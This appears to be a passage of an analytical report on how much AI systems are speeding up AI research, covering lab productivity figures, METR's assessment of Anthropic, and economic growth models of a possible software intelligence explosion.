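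In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom metered GPT-6 Astra's spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices because OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-5.6 Sol's prices turned out to be about half as high, so GPT-6 Astra's unsuccessful attempts actually cost $545 to $572. With that larger budget, the model solved a third problem for $405, but they did not count this solution. $300 bought about twice as many tokens from GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it solved none of the problems, including the two that GPT-6 Astra solved every time. For those two, a better model seems to have mattered more than additional reasoning.

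The scores probably understate mathematical ability, since a model must also translate its argument into Lean. An earlier 18-page proof for another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of code when translated. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtain such results, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from better models and how much from larger budgets.

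### When one solution is enough

Additional attempts can be worth paying for even if they raise a benchmark score only slightly. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a solution is C/p, and trying is worthwhile as long as a solution is worth more than that. Adamczewski and Bloom apply this to the benchmark run, where an attempt costs $300 and succeeds 3 per cent of the time. A solution therefore costs about $10,000, which they say may be considered modest for an important open problem. Someone who values a solution at $50,000 should pay for the benchmark run but not for the additional attempts, which cost $67,000 per solution. At a value of $100,000, both are worth paying for, although the additional attempts raise the score only from 3 to 7 per cent.

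The argument works well in this case because Lean rejects wrong proofs at almost no cost and a proof only has to be found once. A better AI training method also only has to be found once, since a developer can use it in every later run. But training methods are harder to check, because testing a proposed method takes at least one training run, and a large one if the method's benefit depends on scale. The cost of testing then has to be added to C, and with many thousands of proposals it could easily exceed the cost of having agents produce them.

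## Developers' measurements of AI-assisted research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much their own models speed up AI research. Most of these figures measure the amount of work done, such as lines of code or completed tasks, and the companies collect nearly all of them themselves. Faster work raises capability only if it leads to more useful discoveries, those discoveries make the next large training run more efficient, and the added efficiency improves what the model can do. Only one measurement below, the growth of Anthropic's internal benchmark index, uses a general capability scale.

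### A 52-fold speed-up

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the largest number. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude repeatedly rewrites and times the code, and the new version must pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4's version ran about 3 times as fast as the original on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's version ran about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code run 4 times as fast.

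A true 52-fold efficiency gain for a frontier training run would add about 22 ECI points, assuming 13 points per tenfold increase in effective compute (the base-10 logarithm of 52 is 1.72). At the recent pace of 15 points a year, that is about 18 months of progress. Even at 9 points per tenfold increase, the gain would equal about a year of progress.

Anthropic warns against treating this speed-up as a real-world training speed-up. Its size depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and frontier developers have strong reasons to remove waste from their own training code before an expensive run. If, for illustration, such code already ran the chips at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, perfect code for the same calculation could run at most 2.5 times faster. This one-time gain would be worth about 5 points.

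Faster code is also different from a more efficient method. FlashAttention, for example, does its arithmetic in less time without reducing the number of operations. The developer can then fit a larger training run into the same month, which raises physical compute but not algorithmic efficiency. A change that speeds up a small model may also do less for a large one.

Comparing models is more informative because they all work on the same task. The rise from 3 to 52 shows that newer models are far better at optimising code when someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result, but not how much cheaper Anthropic's own training runs became.

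In another Anthropic experiment, closer to open-ended research, agents running on Claude studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

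### Code, surveys and research output

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged to production, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This share includes only lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because its tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

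Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his personal opinion, thinks the eightfold increase in code is still informative, though he notes that colleagues disagree. He argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. In a simplified calculation where 1 per cent more code raises research output by 0.4 per cent, with everything else unchanged, eight times the code multiplies output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3. If 1 per cent more code raises output by only 0.2 per cent, the factor is about 1.5.

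The assumption about the value of each line is the weak point. Anthropic reports that its staff now use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as building exploratory tools and making long-postponed repairs. In April 2026, Claude delivered over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Such work is useful, but each additional line may contribute much less to the next model than the lines engineers wrote when code took longer to write.

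In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees from its research teams about their output, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls this very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

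In later informal polls on Slack, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

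Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that this share, as rated by its own models, rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. This share can rise quickly without speeding up research by much. If the work that Claude led had previously taken 26 per cent of researchers' time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The speedup could be larger if Claude also helped with the rest. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027.

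The slowest remaining step limits how much AI can speed up research, a principle known in computer science as Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. Choosing what to work on could become another. To test its models at this, the company picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour and asked the models for a better next step. A separate Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 51 per cent of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent. But at 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

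Anthropic argues that this may not matter much because most AI progress comes from many small steps, in which developers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. The ablation experiments are evidence against this account of progress, since two changes accounted for most of the explained efficiency growth. But the experiments did not cover post-training, where small steps may matter more.

### OpenAI's records of agents at work

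OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this OpenAI means an AI that handles clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, even tasks on which a skilled researcher would spend several days. The report bases this on OpenAI's own measurements, most of them about use:

- By mid-August 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been shorter than that of the humans.
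- The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's public prices. At the 90th percentile, the figure was over $7,000.
- The number of experiments per active experimenter was higher in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025.

The first two figures measure inputs to research. An agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing still counts as one workday. More experiments bring OpenAI closer to finding better methods, but the company notes that its available compute has also grown significantly, so agents may not account for the whole increase in experiments. It expects overall progress to lag behind these numbers because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time. High-level planning made up a minimal part of the text its agents produced.

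Experimental compute may already be scarce. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August for security reasons, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59 per cent within a week. Researchers had other uses ready, and about 85 per cent of the freed capacity went to other models. If compute limits the number of experiments, additional agents can help by choosing and designing experiments better, but not by running more of them.

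Success rates come closer to measuring useful output. OpenAI used an AI system to group the tasks researchers gave to agents by how long a person would probably have needed, and to judge whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose in several of the time ranges. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

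Ramez Naam estimates from these records that the models succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. This estimate and OpenAI's description of an intern that can do several days' work can both be true, because they use different standards. OpenAI's definition allows human direction and names no success rate, while Naam requires four successes out of five without help. A system that often needs correcting on long tasks can meet OpenAI's standard and fall far short of Naam's. Naam's standard is more relevant to forecasts of research without human labour, but an agent that needs two corrections in a day's work may still speed up research today by saving most of that day.

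### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an outside organisation, worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to the summary of its access that thezvi quotes, METR saw benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on agents, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

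The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that this index includes internal as well as external benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. METR found that progress on Anthropic's index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, so the most recent year of progress would have taken about two years at the earlier pace.

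This ratio depends on the models and the dates that go into it. In April 2026, before METR's study, Anthropic had published estimates of its own with different breakpoints. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break at Opus 4.6, only a little later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, because a single large jump then dominated a short period. METR had more data after the break. The Indian Express mentions three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives METR's results for other ways of analysing the benchmarks:

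| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR, with those models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2 times (possibly 1.3 or 3) |

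The fourth row has received too little attention. METR warns that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually low. If so, part of the acceleration comes from a weak starting period, and it should look smaller in a comparison with the whole industry, which it does. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated improvements in real use.

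METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, after setting aside faster growth in training compute as a cause. The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. They are weaker evidence than the benchmark trend, because surveys of this kind tend to give exaggerated estimates and nobody could run the same company without AI for comparison. METR thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting people and has so far contributed little fully autonomously.

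The size of this acceleration surprised many people, including METR's team. METR had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on growing compute to prevent a marked acceleration unless some other input to research grew a great deal. At the conversion rates from the benchmark trends, nearly doubling the pace of capability growth without faster growth in compute would require efficiency to add more than 19 ECI points a year instead of about 6, roughly three times its usual contribution. Either AI assistance has made Anthropic's search for better methods far more productive, or the index overstates the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, or both.

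METR's data on algorithmic efficiency could help decide between these explanations, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It also redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating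 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes.

METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, although it was not confident and had changed its mind about them several times. This finding concerns a company whose compute is still growing, so it provides little evidence about how long AI systems could keep improving methods on a fixed stock of chips.

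### A doubling, or not quite

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. According to thezvi, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's figure of "about twice", from six weeks later, does not contradict the card, because it covers acceleration from every cause. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone raised it to 1.72. At the same share, the total would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to have doubled the pace.

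METR's central estimates are therefore compatible with the system card, but its interval is wide enough to allow the opposite conclusion. At the upper end, a total of 2.8, AI's part would be 2.44. METR's estimate also describes a later period, October, and draws on models that Anthropic had only just finished training. AI's contribution grew during the year, so a doubling due to AI in October would have been too recent to count as sustained in September.

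The two figures may also have different baselines. METR compares today's pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI. Anthropic's August risk report, as Benzinga (2026) describes it, compares the pace of research with what it would be without AI. Without AI, progress might have slowed by now because good ideas had become harder to find. In that case, AI could have doubled the pace relative to research without AI, even if the pace had risen by less than that since METR's baseline period.

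In the public version of its August report, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, thought this more likely too high than too low, and still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models were low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2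 to be scientifically meaningful, but it can determine whether a company reports that it has crossed a threshold.

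## Growth models with one measure of progress

METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance. If AI systems took over all of AI research, their discoveries would also improve the systems doing the research, and progress might keep speeding up even without more chips. Growth models from economics can be used to work out when that would happen. Most versions applied to AI track a single quantity, usually algorithmic efficiency, and this section measures progress on that scale unless otherwise stated. These models include capability only through an assumption about how much research labour an efficiency gain provides.

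### The Jones equation

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Applied to AI, A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the amount of research labour. The equation has three parts:

1. If each researcher raised efficiency by a fixed percentage a year, the growth rate of A would be δL, where δ is the productivity of one researcher.
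2. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate, so L gets an exponent λ of at most 1. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace.
3. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so the equation divides by A^β. With β = 0.5, the same researchers improve efficiency at half the previous percentage rate once it has risen fourfold.

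Together:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

With a constant number of human researchers, growth slows down as A rises. AI researchers change this, because a developer with a fixed stock of compute C can run more of them as they become more efficient. If L = C × A, the equation becomes

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

A higher A now brings more researchers but also makes new ideas harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

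### When doublings get shorter

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers, then four, then eight. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling takes:

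| Doubling | Researchers | Papers triple | Papers double | Papers rise by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.8 papers, 0.8 months |
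| Value of r | | 0.63 | 1 | 1.71 |

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. All three cases have diminishing returns, since every doubling takes more papers than the last, but in the final column the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. The times in that column add up to eight months, after which efficiency would be infinite. Nobody expects this to happen literally, because r has to fall to zero as software approaches the physical limit for a given stock of chips.

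Progress can be fast even below the threshold. If software efficiency first doubles in a month and r is 0.7, five doublings take about ten months and make software 32 times as efficient. At the conversion rates from the benchmark trends, that gain would add 14 to 20 ECI points, so capability would grow at roughly its recent pace or somewhat faster without any new chips.

With r = 3, all the doublings together would take less than three months, so the distance to the limit would affect the size of the gain far more than its duration. If the limit were 30 doublings away instead of 10, progress would last less than a day longer, but efficiency would end up a million times higher. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) estimated this distance for their simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They asked various people how far efficiency could rise above that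 of the human brain. In a discussion of the paper, one of its authors called these estimates especially speculative. He accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range, and that very dramatic outcomes are more likely than the simulations implied.

### What the data say about r

To estimate r, one divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, most of them by Epoch AI:

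| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They give most weight to image recognition, where Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers. The last row is a rough calculation based on a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year and growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

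From these figures, Eth and Davidson make a best guess of 1 to 4 for AI software today. This includes raising the figures by up to a factor of two for improvements such as better post-training, and perhaps by another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips. The second factor of two is a guess about how much software progress adds to capability beyond efficiency, and no measurement supports it. Another weakness is that the image recognition figure measures training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on inference efficiency.

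Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates in 2025. When they measured effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates were above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models. The uncertainty was large enough to include values below 1.

They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute. Since late 2022, OpenAI's compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while efficiency in the field had grown about threefold. In natural logarithms, these rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of about two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, which leaves one third for labour. Their formula then gives

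r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

The value of r depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth used in the numerator. Ho's later guess of tenfold growth a year gives an r of 2.0, while the 1.9-fold rate from the comparison of GPT-2 and nanochat gives 0.56. The disagreement over the historical records is therefore large enough to move r across the threshold.

The measures of effort are not much better. Language models use ideas from image recognition and from universities, and OpenAI's budget does not include the work that produced them. Ho and Whitfill think that academic staff and compute grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r. They also had to assume that efficiency grew at a constant rate, because they had only its average growth rate for the period.

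### More copies or better researchers

Under the assumption L = C × A, every efficiency gain means more copies of the same AI researcher. Ho and Whitfill use a more general version in which research labour grows as A^c. If A is inference efficiency, c is 1, because halving the compute needed to run a model doubles the number of copies that can be run. If A is training efficiency, the developer gets a more capable model, and c is 1 only if a model trained with twice the effective compute does as much work as two copies of the original.

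Progress then accelerates only if c × r is above 1, where the exponent c describes how well efficiency gains translate into research ability. If c is 0.5, for example, r has to be above 2. None of these studies measured c. The elasticities for loss or time horizon cannot be used in place of c, because nobody knows how much more research a model does when its time horizon doubles.

Tadepalli objects to counting copies at all. If efficiency could always make up for lack of ability, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. Similarly, Ho and Whitfill write that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

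One reply is that the growth models start later. Eth and Davidson assume AI systems that can already do every task in AI research, so the copies are more like professional researchers than first-year students. They estimate that the chips used to train such a system could then run millions of copies. The first copies might need thousands of seconds of reasoning to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies might initially do the work of only a few thousand experts.

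Toby Ord gives a second reply in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He agrees that a model of efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. But he argues that AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever it sped up progress. A model that only adds copies therefore gives something like a lower bound on the speed of progress.

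That bound still depends on how well the copies work together. The historical estimates of r reflect human researchers, who joined the field over many years and worked in many organisations. Suppose r was 1.4 for them, with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.57. If teams of AI agents had a λ of only 0.44, which is one way to fit Naam's figure for 100 agents, r would fall to 0.77 and progress would slow. More capable agents could make up for this, but a model with one measure of progress cannot show by how much. Newer models therefore track efficiency and capability separately.

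### A tenfold gain as a difference between people

Ryan Greenblatt tried to express the value of efficiency gains in terms of human ability in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. He considers the period after AI systems have fully automated AI research and are about as good as the best people. A developer could then use a tenfold gain in effective compute to obtain all of the following at once:

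- three times as many copies
- 1.25 times the speed
- an improvement in ability of about 1.2 standard deviations among people in the profession, or alternatively a 20-fold improvement in rank, such as from 200th best to 10th best

The extra copies and speed provide 3.75 times as much labour. For copies, speed and ability together to be worth ten times as many researchers, as in the simple Jones model, the improved ability would have to make each researcher about 2.7 times as productive. Greenblatt does not estimate this factor, but he believes that the best research scientists at AI companies make much better use of experimental compute than the median one. If that remains true above the human range, c could be 1 or higher.

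He expects about six tenfold gains in the first year after full automation. This would be 54 to 78 points on the ECI, or around four to five years of progress at the recent pace. His own estimate is about five years.

| | At full automation | After six tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Total labour, in researchers | 1 million | 4 billion |
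| Ability in AI research | about 10th best person | more than 6 standard deviations above the best person |

To illustrate the last row, Greenblatt imagines a profession with two million members, whose best member is about 5 standard deviations above the median. The AI systems would be more than 11 standard deviations above the median, and he thinks human variation probably ends at 7 to 9.

Greenblatt's evidence for the gain in ability comes partly from exams. GPT-4 scored between 0.5 and 1.4 standard deviations higher than GPT-3.5 on admission tests for American universities and law schools, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. In programming and mathematics competitions, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about one standard deviation higher than the model before it. Greenblatt assumes that compute increased tenfold at each of these steps, but this seems to refer mainly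 to reinforcement learning, which was then a small part of training. The steps therefore don't show how much ability would improve if effective compute for all of training increased tenfold.

Other comparisons give higher values. Greenblatt gets 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase from the correlation between brain size and IQ, and 2 to 4 from the Go program AlphaGo Zero, or closer to 1 if the program is not allowed to search ahead during play. He prefers standard deviations to ranks, though he suspects that they overestimate progress near the top of the human range and that ranks underestimate it beyond that range. He calls the exercise speculative, gives his figure "huge error bars", and warns that returns to ability might diminish soon after AI systems pass the best people. A gain of one standard deviation on an exam may also help little in research, where nobody has written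 the questions in advance.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

A large AI workforce still needs compute to test its ideas. Ho and Whitfill therefore model research effort with a Cobb–Douglas function, as labour to the power of one third multiplied by experimental compute to the power of two thirds. With compute fixed, eight times as much labour only doubles research effort. The returns to research from automated labour alone are then a third of r, which puts all of their estimates below 1. The estimate of 0.95 becomes 0.32, and each doubling takes more than four times as long as the last.

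Getting back above the threshold this way would require efficiency to have grown more than 30-fold a year in the past, with the same growth in staff and compute. That is far above the threefold rate they used, but within Ho's later interval of 2- to 50-fold growth.

A Cobb–Douglas function still lets labour replace compute to some extent. If researchers cannot do without experiments, adding labour eventually achieves nothing, and progress depends on experimental compute whatever the value of r. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data to test which case is closer to the truth and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Labour and compute appeared to be substitutes in the first version. In the second, which assumes that useful experiments must be near the size of the largest current models, they appeared to be very strong complements, meaning that neither is of much use without the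 other.

OpenAI's growth rates show why this assumption matters. Its compute, measured in FLOP, grew about 3.7-fold a year, much faster than its staff, so compute per researcher rose rapidly. But the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, so the number of experiments of that size that OpenAI could run stayed flat or fell slightly.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a tenfold efficiency gain allowed ten times as many equally informative experiments on the same chips, experiments would grow as fast as the AI workforce. Fixed compute would then no longer lower Ho and Whitfill's estimate, which would return to 0.95 even if labour and experiments were perfect complements. Without any such saving, the estimate stays at 0.32.

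The actual saving depends on what researchers need to test. If they have to test a new idea in a run with nearly as many FLOP as the next frontier model, the test takes as much compute as before. The ablation experiments suggest that this matters for methods whose gains depend on scale, such as the transformer, but less for methods that help equally at every size.

Eth and Davidson suggest several other ways around the shortage. AI researchers could remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, extrapolate from smaller runs, or focus on prompting and other methods that need little compute. They accept that these workarounds may still lower r substantially. They also note that when compute was growing, researchers could make easy discoveries at each new scale, which they could not do with a fixed stock of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence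 explosion?* (2026) adds that a lack of training data could slow progress too.

### The time each round takes

In the Jones equation, every small improvement contributes to research immediately, but developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it prevents efficiency from becoming infinite in a finite time, however strong the feedback. If each round takes at least a month, for example, there can be at most twelve in a year, and each improves efficiency by a finite amount.

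Infinite growth in a finite time requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their sum is finite. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a month, and so on, add up to two months. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month, and so on, also become ever shorter, but their sum grows without limit. Ord thinks that generation times will almost certainly reach a minimum, because some steps always take time.

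In the fastest case in Eth and Davidson's example, the doublings took 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If each generation must take at least one month and still doubles efficiency, growth stops accelerating after the third doubling and continues at one doubling a month. Even so, efficiency rises about a thousandfold in the first year. A minimum generation time therefore rules out the most extreme outcome but allows very fast progress. Ord himself points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

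Training runs that take months are the most obvious limit. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten them. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a developer could train in a third of the time and still use ten times the effective compute. The new model would gain 9 to 13 ECI points, compared with 13 to 19 with a full-length run.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle limits progress once research is fast enough. In its model, improvements shared between organisations can make progress self-amplifying for the whole field even if it is not for any single developer. An r estimated from one company's records could therefore leave out part of the feedback.

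Ord also concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no estimate of returns over a limited period can prove or rule out an explosion, because returns may change later. An r above 1 today and a generation time that keeps falling are both evidence for continued acceleration. He suggests requiring developers to report their generation times.

### Feedback through chips and investment

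Assuming a fixed stock of chips isolates the effect of software, but AI systems could also help design chips, and the income they generate could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both effects. In its model, research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth accelerates without limit if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none is strong enough alone.

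In a simplified calculation with two sectors, a small contribution from chip research can make growth accelerate when it would have slowed with software research alone. Suppose AI systems do all software research, with an r of 0.7, and 1 per cent more AI labour also raises research effort on chips by 0.05 per cent. Eth and Davidson cite a historical r of about 7 for computing hardware in general. One per cent more AI labour then leads to 0.7 per cent more efficiency and 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 per cent more computing power for the same money. Together these increase AI labour by 1.05 per cent, more than the initial 1 per cent, so growth accelerates. With an r of 5 for chips, their figure for recent AI chips, the total is 0.95 per cent and growth slows.

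In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. This result held despite bottlenecks, as long as further tasks were automated fast enough. The simple calculation suggests how sensitive such a result can be to the returns in each sector. It also leaves out the time needed to build factories and replace old chips, which would probably make feedback through hardware take effect much more slowly than feedback through software.

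Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that software feedback alone would sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent, compared with about 65 per cent for better chip technology alone and 80 per cent for higher chip production alone. Forethought thus considers chip production, the slowest of these loops, the most likely to keep accelerating. The value of r is most disputed for software, the fastest loop.

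## Growth models that separate efficiency from capability

A growth model with a single measure of progress must assume how much research an efficiency gain provides, and nobody has measured that. Two models published in autumn 2026 split this assumption into parts that researchers can estimate separately. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the ECI and ask how much research each additional point is worth. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli measures capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do.

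### Around the loop

Cunningham and colleagues hold human labour and physical compute constant and follow an efficiency gain through a loop:

1. A better method raises algorithmic efficiency, and with it the effective compute of the next training run.
2. The additional effective compute makes the next model more capable.
3. The more capable model contributes more to research.
4. The additional research leads to further efficiency gains, though each one takes more effort than the last.

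Progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips if

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

All three terms are elasticities. The returns to research are the r of the single-measure models, and the other two terms together replace the unmeasured exponent c. If the product is 1.2, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to enough research for roughly another 1.2 per cent, and each further gain is larger than the last. If the product is 0.8, each gain is smaller than the last.

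Cunningham and colleagues call the growing case "self-sustaining acceleration". METR's researchers avoid giving "recursive self-improvement" a technical meaning because some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for fully autonomous progress or growth faster than exponential (METR, 2026). As in the single-measure models, full automation of research does not guarantee acceleration.

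The effect of efficiency on capability is the best measured of the three terms. If capability depends only on effective compute, efficiency has the same elasticity as training compute, which is 6.5 when capability is measured as the exponential of the ECI. Doubling efficiency then adds about 4.5 ECI points. The returns to efficiency and to compute could differ for methods that help large runs more than small ones.

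### What an ECI point has to be worth

For the returns to research, Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, because efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year. The condition then requires 6.5 times the unknown term to exceed 1, so the unknown term must be larger than about 0.15. This means a model that scores one ECI point higher has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

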